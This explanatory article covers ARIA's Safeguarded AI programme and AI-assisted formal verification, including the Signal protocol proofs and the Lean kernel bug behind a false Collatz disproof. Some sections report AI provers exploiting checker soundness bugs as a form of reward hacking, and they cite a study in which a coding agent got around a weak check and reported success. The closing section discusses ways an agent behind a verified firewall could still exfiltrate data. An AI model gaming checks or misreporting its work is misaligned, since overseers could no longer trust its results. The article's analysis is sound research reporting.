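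Similar scores can prove that something good eventually happens. If a non-negative score starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 a minute on average until an empty tank has recovered, the average wait is at most 20 minutes, because the average score can't fall below zero. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a list of the programme's theory projects, includes work by Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, which can express both kinds of requirement.

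### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A certificate can prove that a reservoir's flood risk is below 0.5% a year, but not that 0.5% is the right limit. Residents downstream may want a lower limit, while farmers may accept more risk if that lets the reservoir store more water for their crops.

The programme treats this as a research problem for the social sciences as well as for mathematics. Part of the problem is elicitation, which means helping people work out and state what they want. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a February call for software developers, asked for tools that would elicit formal specifications from people with different interests and explain those specifications. The tools would also let users examine sample runs and revise a specification when a counterexample exposed a mistake. For example, a resident who accepts "a flood risk of 0.5%" might change her mind after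 seeing that all the predicted floods hit her street.

The other part is aggregation, which means combining people's preferences into one specification. Ammann's thesis suggests drawing on social choice theory, the study of methods for making collective decisions, and on mathematical solutions to bargaining problems. To see how much the method matters, suppose each group scores three possible limits by how much it would gain compared with having no agreement:

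| Yearly flood limit | Residents' gain | Farmers' gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5% | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| 2% | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

Adding the gains favours a limit of 2%. John Nash's bargaining solution multiplies them instead, which favours 0.5%. Multiplying has the advantage that the scale each party uses for its scores doesn't affect the result. If the residents doubled all their scores, the sum would favour 0.1%, but the product would still favour 0.5%.

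Ammann is also interested in cases where people's attitudes to risk are only partly known. If the farmers' gain from a 2% limit could be between 5 and 12, the product would be at most 12, so the 0.5% limit would still be chosen.

However, Nash's method depends on what would happen without an agreement. If the farmers could expect a gain of 3 anyway, their gains from the three limits would be −2, 1 and 9. They would reject the first limit, and the product would be larger for 2% than for 0.5%. A group with a strong position before the talks can therefore get a riskier limit. Mathematics can show this effect, but whether it is fair is a political question. So is who should take part, since people who will move to the town in ten years have no scores in the table.

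A regulator also has to know that the certificate describes the controller in use. Ammann's thesis suggests adapting methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a claim is true without revealing the confidential information behind it.

### Power grids, office work and medicines

ARIA selected nine teams for the first phase of applications. According to Funds for Companies, which reproduced ARIA's call, these were pilots in which teams would learn what customers needed, start collecting data and design ways to evaluate controllers. The second phase was meant to use the programme's own tools.

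The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes two of the projects. One of them, SAGEflex, concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect to its grid. Small changes in when these devices run could free up as much energy as several large power stations produce. Managing them centrally would be too complex, so the researchers are studying multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which devices learn to make their own decisions while working together.

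Grid companies have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. Devices that each stay within their own limits can still overload the grid together. Suppose a street's transformer can supply 200 kilowatts, and 40 cars each charge at 7 kilowatts when electricity is cheap. Together they draw 280 kilowatts. A specification therefore has to cover the total load, and the world model has to describe how all the devices respond to the same price. The team planned to produce safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform for comparing and scaling up methods.

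The other Oxford project, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, concerns AI that analyses or automates business processes. The team planned to build probabilistic models of these processes and check them with PRISM, software that calculates how likely a model is to reach a given state. For example, if an AI misdirects 5% of insurance claims and a later check misses 10% of those, 0.5% of all claims remain misdirected. The calculation is exact, but the two error rates have to come from the insurer's records.

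A third project, SAILS, deals with medicine supply chains. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to test and expand these uses. This is evidence that firms are interested and that parts of their work can be modelled, but not yet that a certified controller can deliver medicines more reliably than existing methods.

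Under the 2025 timetable, ARIA would choose two to four application areas in July 2026, and teams would deliver products or real pilot deployments by the end of 2027. ARIA later cancelled the second phase for these applications, although it let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few. These projects could therefore end before any team tests the complete workflow.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand

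ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the AI components of the gatekeeper. It offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to prepare proposals, and warned that it might choose none of them for the main award. In November 2025 it announced that it had stopped the competition.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon gain many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop, so a specialised team would add much less. He already expected to reject all the applicants when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. The £18 million went to the software tools instead.

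Dalrymple based this judgement partly on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI models can complete. The measurements he cited cover software work, so they are weaker evidence that a model can describe a power grid correctly or train a controller that provably keeps it stable. The cancelled strand also had a purpose that better general-purpose models can't fulfil. ARIA believed the strand's results could be misused, so it wanted the winning organisation to set new standards for security and governance.

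ARIA gave another reason when it dropped the second phase of applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way than a general-purpose chat service to give people access to powerful AI. That plan assumed companies might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA now considered false. Ammann's thesis adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, and focuses instead on making society more resilient.

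These decisions provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper would work technically, because ARIA withdrew the funding for the AI components before awarding it. But they count against relying on gatekeepers as a near-term policy, because gatekeepers, like provably compliant hardware, must be widely adopted to protect against dangerous AI in general.

### Proving software secure

Software that nobody can break into protects its users even when the attacker's AI has no gatekeeper. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. A specification might require the firewall to forward a message only if it came from an approved device. An attacker could still steal an approved device and send messages from it without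 finding a flaw in the firewall.

ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), accepts this limit. It argues that defenders have the advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a machine. If a proof covers everything a program can do with any input, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. The argument does not cover deceiving staff, badly configured systems, supply chain tampering or leaks through physical effects. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

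In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters), Ammann explains why using AI to find and repair bugs isn't enough. Better tools for finding bugs help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also need time to install each repair. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. The obstacle has been the amount of work required, since the proof for seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

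ARIA expects AI to reduce this cost. It cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which existing language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in a Rust-based language and 27% in Lean. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published five months later, reports machine-written security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Both results support the decision to rely on general-purpose models for proofs. However, the benchmark supplied the specifications, so it didn't test whether the models could write good ones.

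If AI can write most of the proofs, people will need to spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme's tools are meant to help them do so. Ammann's thesis describes a shared database that would accept a theorem only if its proof passes a check. This would let many AI agents add results without having to trust each other. Human reviewers would look for hidden assumptions and study unusual cases.

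The 2026 call set out a competition between builders and attackers in eight-week rounds. A team spends six weeks building and verifying software. An independent "red team", which can watch all of this work, then has a week to break the software. The builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target. ARIA included the red team because a specification may be incomplete, a team may overlook a method of attack, and the trusted base may contain a false assumption. A successful attack would reveal such a gap, but a week without a successful attack would be only modest evidence that no gap exists.

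The call offered £20 million, and ARIA later awarded £22 million to eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices. ARIA describes the awards as a test of whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Under the call's timetable, the first projects would start on 1 September 2026, and the red team would test them in mid-October. The work can continue until November 2027.

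These projects could provide good evidence on whether AI can produce large proofs that people can rely on, which is one part of the original plan. ARIA chose cybersecurity for its urgency and quick feedback, but it is a weaker test of the world models, where critics such as Hatfield-Dodds expected guaranteed safe AI to fail. A processor is far easier to describe than a river or a street full of electric cars. The projects also require little public debate about acceptable risk, because almost everyone wants a firewall to keep intruders out. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether ARIA will hold another competition for applications in 2027. If it does, the new teams will have less than a year before the programme ends.

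## Machine-written proofs: the Signal protocol and the false Collatz disproof

In turning towards cybersecurity, ARIA assumes that general-purpose AI models can write most of the proofs. Two events in 2026 bear on that assumption. In July, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof that an AI had helped to write. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved security properties of the software that encrypts Signal messages.

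### How a model and a proof checker work together

Language models often produce arguments that look right but aren't. A proof assistant reduces this problem because it checks every step. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) calls the model the "statistical proposer" and the proof assistant the "deductive verifier". The model suggests a step, the proof assistant accepts it or reports an error, and the model uses the response to choose its next attempt.

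Suppose a model has to prove in Lean that the water tank never holds more than 100 litres. The exchange might go as follows:

1. The model tries a tactic for arithmetic. It fails, because no premise directly limits the level at an arbitrary minute.
2. The model tries induction on the number of minutes. Lean accepts this and displays two smaller goals: the level starts at 100 litres or less, and if it is at most 100 in one minute, it is at most 100 in the next.
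3. The arithmetic tactic proves the first goal but not the second. Lean displays what is left to prove, and the premises don't yet include any limit on the level when the valve opens.
4. The model treats "valve open" and "valve shut" as separate cases and adds the rule that the valve opens only at 90 litres or below. The tactic now proves both cases.

The kernel then checks the complete proof, so nobody needs to know why the model tried induction. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proof writing is one of the best uses for language models because a checker rejects their nonsense and forces them to retry. He considered it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" the checker.

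The same feedback can train a model. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the reinforcement-learning algorithm that had taught itself chess and Go. Lean can check AlphaProof's proofs, so no person has to mark them. At the 2024 Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a second system together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

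### From person-years to weeks

Before AI could help, proofs about software took a lot of work. ARIA estimated that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives a figure of 20 person-years, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. By either estimate, each thousand lines of code took about two to three person-years.

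The US defence research agency DARPA was one of the few organisations that could justify this. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012, put seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. A red team given access to one part of the helicopter's software couldn't reach the flight controls.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected in 2023 that AI would make such proofs much easier to produce, but early results were uneven. The 2025 benchmark that ARIA cited tested "vericoding", which means writing a program and its proof from a given formal specification. Models succeeded about three times as often in Dafny as in Lean, probably in part because Dafny passes much of the reasoning to an SMT solver, while in Lean a model has to write more of the argument itself. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many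 complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager".

Larger projects followed in 2026. A June presentation by Lean's developers describes a proof about the Move programming language's borrow checker, which examines how a program shares access to its data. The proof took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. The original compiler took six years, but the agents were translating existing definitions and proofs, which is much easier than inventing them.

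In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified production code for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The tool Aeneas turned the Rust code into a mathematical model in Lean, and agents wrote the proofs without human help. The finished work contains 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust. The proofs show that the code makes no memory errors, never halts unexpectedly and computes the right results. Ho and colleagues also used agents to help translate the published encryption standards into Lean, but found that this still needed expert design and review.

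Tegmark and Omohundro were therefore broadly right about the effort needed to write proofs, but none of these projects shows a comparable fall in the effort needed to decide what to prove.

### What Signal's users need from its encryption

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code project concerned libsignal, the code library Signal uses to run the protocol. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs cover the two main stages of a conversation.

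The first stage, PQXDH, lets two people establish a shared secret even if one is offline, because that person's phone has already left the necessary information on a server. The second stage, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the encryption keys to limit the damage if someone steals one.

In a simplified ratchet, each phone calculates the next key from the current one, K₂ = H(K₁), and then deletes K₁. The function H is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A thief who copies K₅ can calculate K₆ and K₇ but can't work back to K₄, so earlier messages stay secret. From time to time, the phones also agree on a fresh random secret and mix it into the next key. Later messages are then safe again, unless the thief still has access to one of the phones and can copy each new key as it appears.

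"Messages stay private" is therefore too vague to prove. A formal specification has to define what the attacker can do, when the theft happens and which messages must remain secret. "Post-quantum" also needs a precise definition. PQXDH is meant to keep messages secret even if an attacker later gets a quantum computer, but its mutual authentication, which confirms who is at each end, still relies on a conventional assumption that a quantum computer could break.

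### From security goals to machine instructions

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe how researchers and agents divided the work:

1. The researchers defined the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different roles, such as drafting specifications, writing proofs and coordinating the others.
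2. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the instructions of AArch64, a widely used type of processor, and of how its memory and Linux programs behave.
3. Researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The reasoning about the protocol took about 1.2 million lines of Lean.
4. Agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model proved that the compiled program behaves as those specifications require, instruction by instruction. This took another 5.3 million lines.
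5. Agents audited the result and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to check.

The fourth step is unusual because most proofs about encryption protocols concern the design. A programmer can still introduce a flaw when turning a sound design into code, and a compiler can introduce another when turning that code into machine instructions. The seL4 proof from specification to C code had to assume a correct compiler. DeepMind's proof doesn't, because it is about the machine instructions themselves. It does depend on the second step, since the proof may not hold for real processors if the Lean definitions describe even one AArch64 instruction incorrectly.

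Libnanews reports that the whole proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. At 100 lines an hour, one expert would still need 260 hours to read them, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the four weeks the project took.

To test the specifications, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Each time, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications were strong enough to exclude those two flaws, but a specification too weak to exclude a third kind of flaw could have passed the same test.

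The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. DeepMind's researchers say nobody had verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol before, by any method. But they had earlier work to build on. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about the core of Signal's newest key-changing code, which are rechecked automatically whenever an engineer changes that code. In April 2026, Signal, the developers of Lean and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation also launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app.

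It is also unclear how much cheaper the method is, because Google declined to disclose the cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). The computing for those four weeks could have been very expensive, so the comparison with seL4's person-years shows a gain in speed but not necessarily in cost.

### What the Signal proofs leave out

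The proofs by DeepMind's agents assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. They represent the operations by contracts, which state what each one does, and by assumptions about what an attacker can't do. This is normal in cryptography. Nobody has proved, for example, that the mathematical problems behind today's encryption are hard enough to keep it secure. A new algorithm could therefore make messages readable without contradicting the Lean proof.

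The proofs also cover only one compiled version of the library, for Linux, and a small amount of supporting code. The app around the library handles messages before encryption and after decryption. If someone added code to the app that copied every message to another server, the library would still satisfy its specification. The proofs don't cover other companies' apps that use the same protocol either, since those companies may have written or compiled their code differently.

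These exclusions matter more to anyone whose phone might contain spyware than to the engineers responsible for libsignal, who now have strong evidence about the part of the system that would be hardest to check by reading.

### The disproof that wasn't

The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple procedure. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by three and add one. Then repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century.

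On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained none of the placeholders that mark a gap in a Lean proof. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a fault in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true.

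A contradiction implies every statement, so anyone who could prove False could "prove" that the Collatz conjecture is wrong, that it is right, or that a water tank with no controller never overflows.

Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the cause in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets users define their own types of data. For example, a family tree could be defined as a person and a list of their children's family trees. To check a definition nested like this, the kernel builds an auxiliary version of it. Any parameter that the definition's data fields didn't use disappeared from the auxiliary version, and the kernel never checked it. A faulty expression in that position could then lead to a proof of False.

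Lean's front end, which processes what users type, would have caught the faulty expression. The disproof bypassed the front end by using a metaprogram, a program that constructs Lean definitions and proofs, to send the definition directly to the kernel. A mathematician writing ordinary proofs would be very unlikely to trigger the fault by accident.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated fault. In Lean, a projection extracts one field from a record, such as the year from a date. The old version of nanoda didn't verify that a projection matched the type of record, so it could accept the equivalent of extracting the year from a street address. The faulty expression in the disproof was a mismatched projection of this kind:

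| Checker | Did it inspect the parameter? | Could it detect the mismatch? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel before the repair | no | irrelevant | accepted |
| Nanoda, a version about a week old | yes | no | accepted |
| Nanoda, the current version | yes | yes | rejected |

Nanoda's fault had been public for about a week when Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean, suggested instead that AI models had only recently become good enough to find such a fault.

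The developers posted a repair an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day. Lean's release notes (2026) warn that the exploit worked even with comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The notes advise anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. The developers have since added the exploit to a public set of tests for proof checkers (Lean, *Test "nested-unused-param"*).

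### When the prover looks for loopholes

Two checkers protect well against random errors. If each wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in 100 million. But this calculation doesn't apply to a prover that searches for weaknesses. Such a prover needs only one expression that the first checker ignores and the second misreads, and the Collatz disproof contained one.

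Separate checkers can also share a fault. According to de Moura's postmortem, a third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its developers had copied the kernel's treatment of these data types. A checker written from scratch would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

AI has helped to find several other faults in Lean:

- On 22 July, less than a week before the Collatz repair, Lean's developers fixed a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel, where such a program already had easier ways to cheat.
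- Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later used the company's internal models to find another, as Lean's notes record. The kernel stored earlier answers about which expressions were equal and combined them to save time. As a result, the answer to a question could depend on what the kernel had checked before, and a specially constructed input used this to prove False.
- In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed tick marks beside a nonsensical proof of a theorem whose real proof is famously long. The fault was in a function for cutting pieces out of text, entirely outside the kernel.

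The third case shows that anyone who relies on the tick marks is trusting more of Lean than its kernel.

De Moura expects more of this. Openwall (2026) quotes him as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found similar faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so Lean isn't unusual.

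An AI can exploit such a fault without intending to deceive anyone. If training rewards a model for every proof the checker accepts, a fake proof that passes earns the same reward as a real one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with the checker's acceptance as the proxy for a correct proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a study of security software written and verified by coding agents, describes a milder case in which an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

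Kleppmann's "virtually impossible" was therefore too strong. But the July episode lasted only three days, and nobody had to reread the entire disproof to find the fault. Once the developers had repaired the kernel, anyone could recheck old proofs with the new version, and the repair would cause only those that relied on the fault to fail. The Signal proofs appeared more than three months later, and researchers can recheck them the same way whenever someone finds another fault.

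### True for the wrong reason

A proof can pass a perfect kernel and still show nothing useful. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P can never be true, the statement is vacuously true, meaning it is true whatever Q is.

Suppose the water tank's engineer knows that an open valve delivers at least 5 litres a minute, which is 300 litres an hour. She enters the hourly figure by mistake, so the world model now contains both q ≤ 10 and q ≥ 300. No inflow satisfies both. An AI prover can immediately prove "if the inflow obeys the model, the tank never overflows", even for a controller that leaves the valve open forever. It can just as easily prove that the tank is always empty, and the kernel correctly accepts both proofs.

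An engineer can catch this mistake by using an SMT solver to look for values that satisfy all the assumptions at once. If none exist, the specification is vacuous. A specification that passes this test may still cover too little. For example, the ACAS Xu property that applies only when two aircraft are less than a second from meeting would pass.

Vacuous specifications become more dangerous when someone rewards the shortest or most efficient solution. *zk.golf* (Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen, 2026) announced such a contest, organised by the security company zkSecurity. Contestants, including AI models, write circuits for zero-knowledge proofs, which here confirm a calculation without revealing its data. Each circuit is a list of equations, and the most efficient circuit wins. Every entry needs a Lean proof that it meets the organisers' specification.

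A circuit meant to confirm that y is the square of x is sound if y = x² whenever its equations hold. The simplest sound circuit has a single equation, 1 = 0. This equation never holds, so the circuit never confirms any answer, right or wrong, and is vacuously sound. For the same reason, it would also be sound as a check that y = x³.

Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen therefore also require completeness, which means that for every allowed x, the correct y satisfies the equations. The equation 1 = 0 fails this condition. A circuit with no equations would be complete but not sound, because it would accept any y. As with sorting, the two conditions together exclude the useless solutions.

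With both conditions met, the approach worked well in their earlier experiments. They wrote a specification by hand for part of SHA-256, a standard function that produces digital fingerprints of data. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 then wrote a circuit and its proof in a couple of nights, with light guidance. When models later tried to make the circuit more efficient, some of their ideas were wrong, but they couldn't prove those versions correct and went back to others.

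### What people still have to check

The Signal researchers spent most of their effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Comparing real code with the published research on the protocol also severely tested that research, since a description that satisfies a human reader may not be exact enough for Lean.

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes what can happen when a specification requires too little. One program for encoding data in a post-quantum scheme was correct for only one of the scheme's settings. Another had a transposition error in its key derivation but passed every proof requirement. If a specification requires only that a key has the right length and that the program never crashes, a program that mixes up the values used to derive the key will satisfy it.

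Asking an AI to write the specification doesn't remove the problem, as the company rules in *interwhen* showed. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, rejects letting AI write both the goals and the proofs. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that he compared this to letting the AI set its own exam. As a compromise, his team let models help with the drafts while people reviewed every specification.

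*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) goes further in limiting what the agents can influence. Its agents built programs that check the answers of SMT solvers and similar tools, so users don't have to trust the tools themselves. People review a frozen specification of 2,546 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, along with 2,538 lines that restate it for a Rust verifier. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of proofs and verified code, or 26 for every line of specification. The agents' own tests and reports don't count as evidence, and an automatic check looks for vacuous specifications. Users still have to trust other software, including the Rust compiler and the program that reads the solver's input.

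Specifications are usually easier to review than the code they describe. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen cite the example of verifying an RSA digital signature, a common way to confirm who sent a message. The method takes a few lines to state with ordinary whole numbers, but a circuit for it is extremely complicated because it has to handle very large numbers in small pieces. A reviewer who knows the method can compare the specification with the published standard and leave the circuit to the proof checker.

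Reviewers need to test a specification as well as read it. They can try to satisfy it with an absurd program, such as a sorting program that always returns an empty list. The DeepMind team did something similar when it put old bugs back into Signal's code. If such a program passes, the specification is missing a requirement. These tests need people who know what the software is for, because a model that misinterprets its purpose may also fail to generate the example that would expose the gap.

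### Code written by AI and the behaviour of AI

The Signal proofs show that one fixed program, which people wrote, has certain properties, not that Gemini 4 Carbon is safe. Likewise, if an AI writes a program and proves it correct, the proof covers that program but not what the AI will do next.

The title of *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* refers to a related difference. A Σ₁ statement claims that at least one computer-checkable example exists, such as a valid proof of a theorem, so finding one example proves it. A Π₁ statement claims that a checkable condition holds in every case, such as that an agent never takes a forbidden action. Proving this takes a general argument, like the invariant for the tank, because a later step could still be forbidden however many harmless ones came before.

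Such an argument is possible for libsignal because every machine instruction has an exact meaning and the program doesn't change while it runs. An agent's next action depends on a network with billions of parameters and on whatever text it reads. Even if someone could analyse the network, a proof that the agent never harms anyone would still need a definition of harm and a world model that includes people.

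Verified software can still restrict an agent. Suppose a company runs an agent on a computer whose only connection to the outside passes through a verified firewall. If the specification allows messages to only three addresses, the agent can't send data to a fourth by exploiting a bug in the firewall, however capable the agent is. It could still send a harmful message to one of the three, or persuade an employee to carry the data out on a memory stick.
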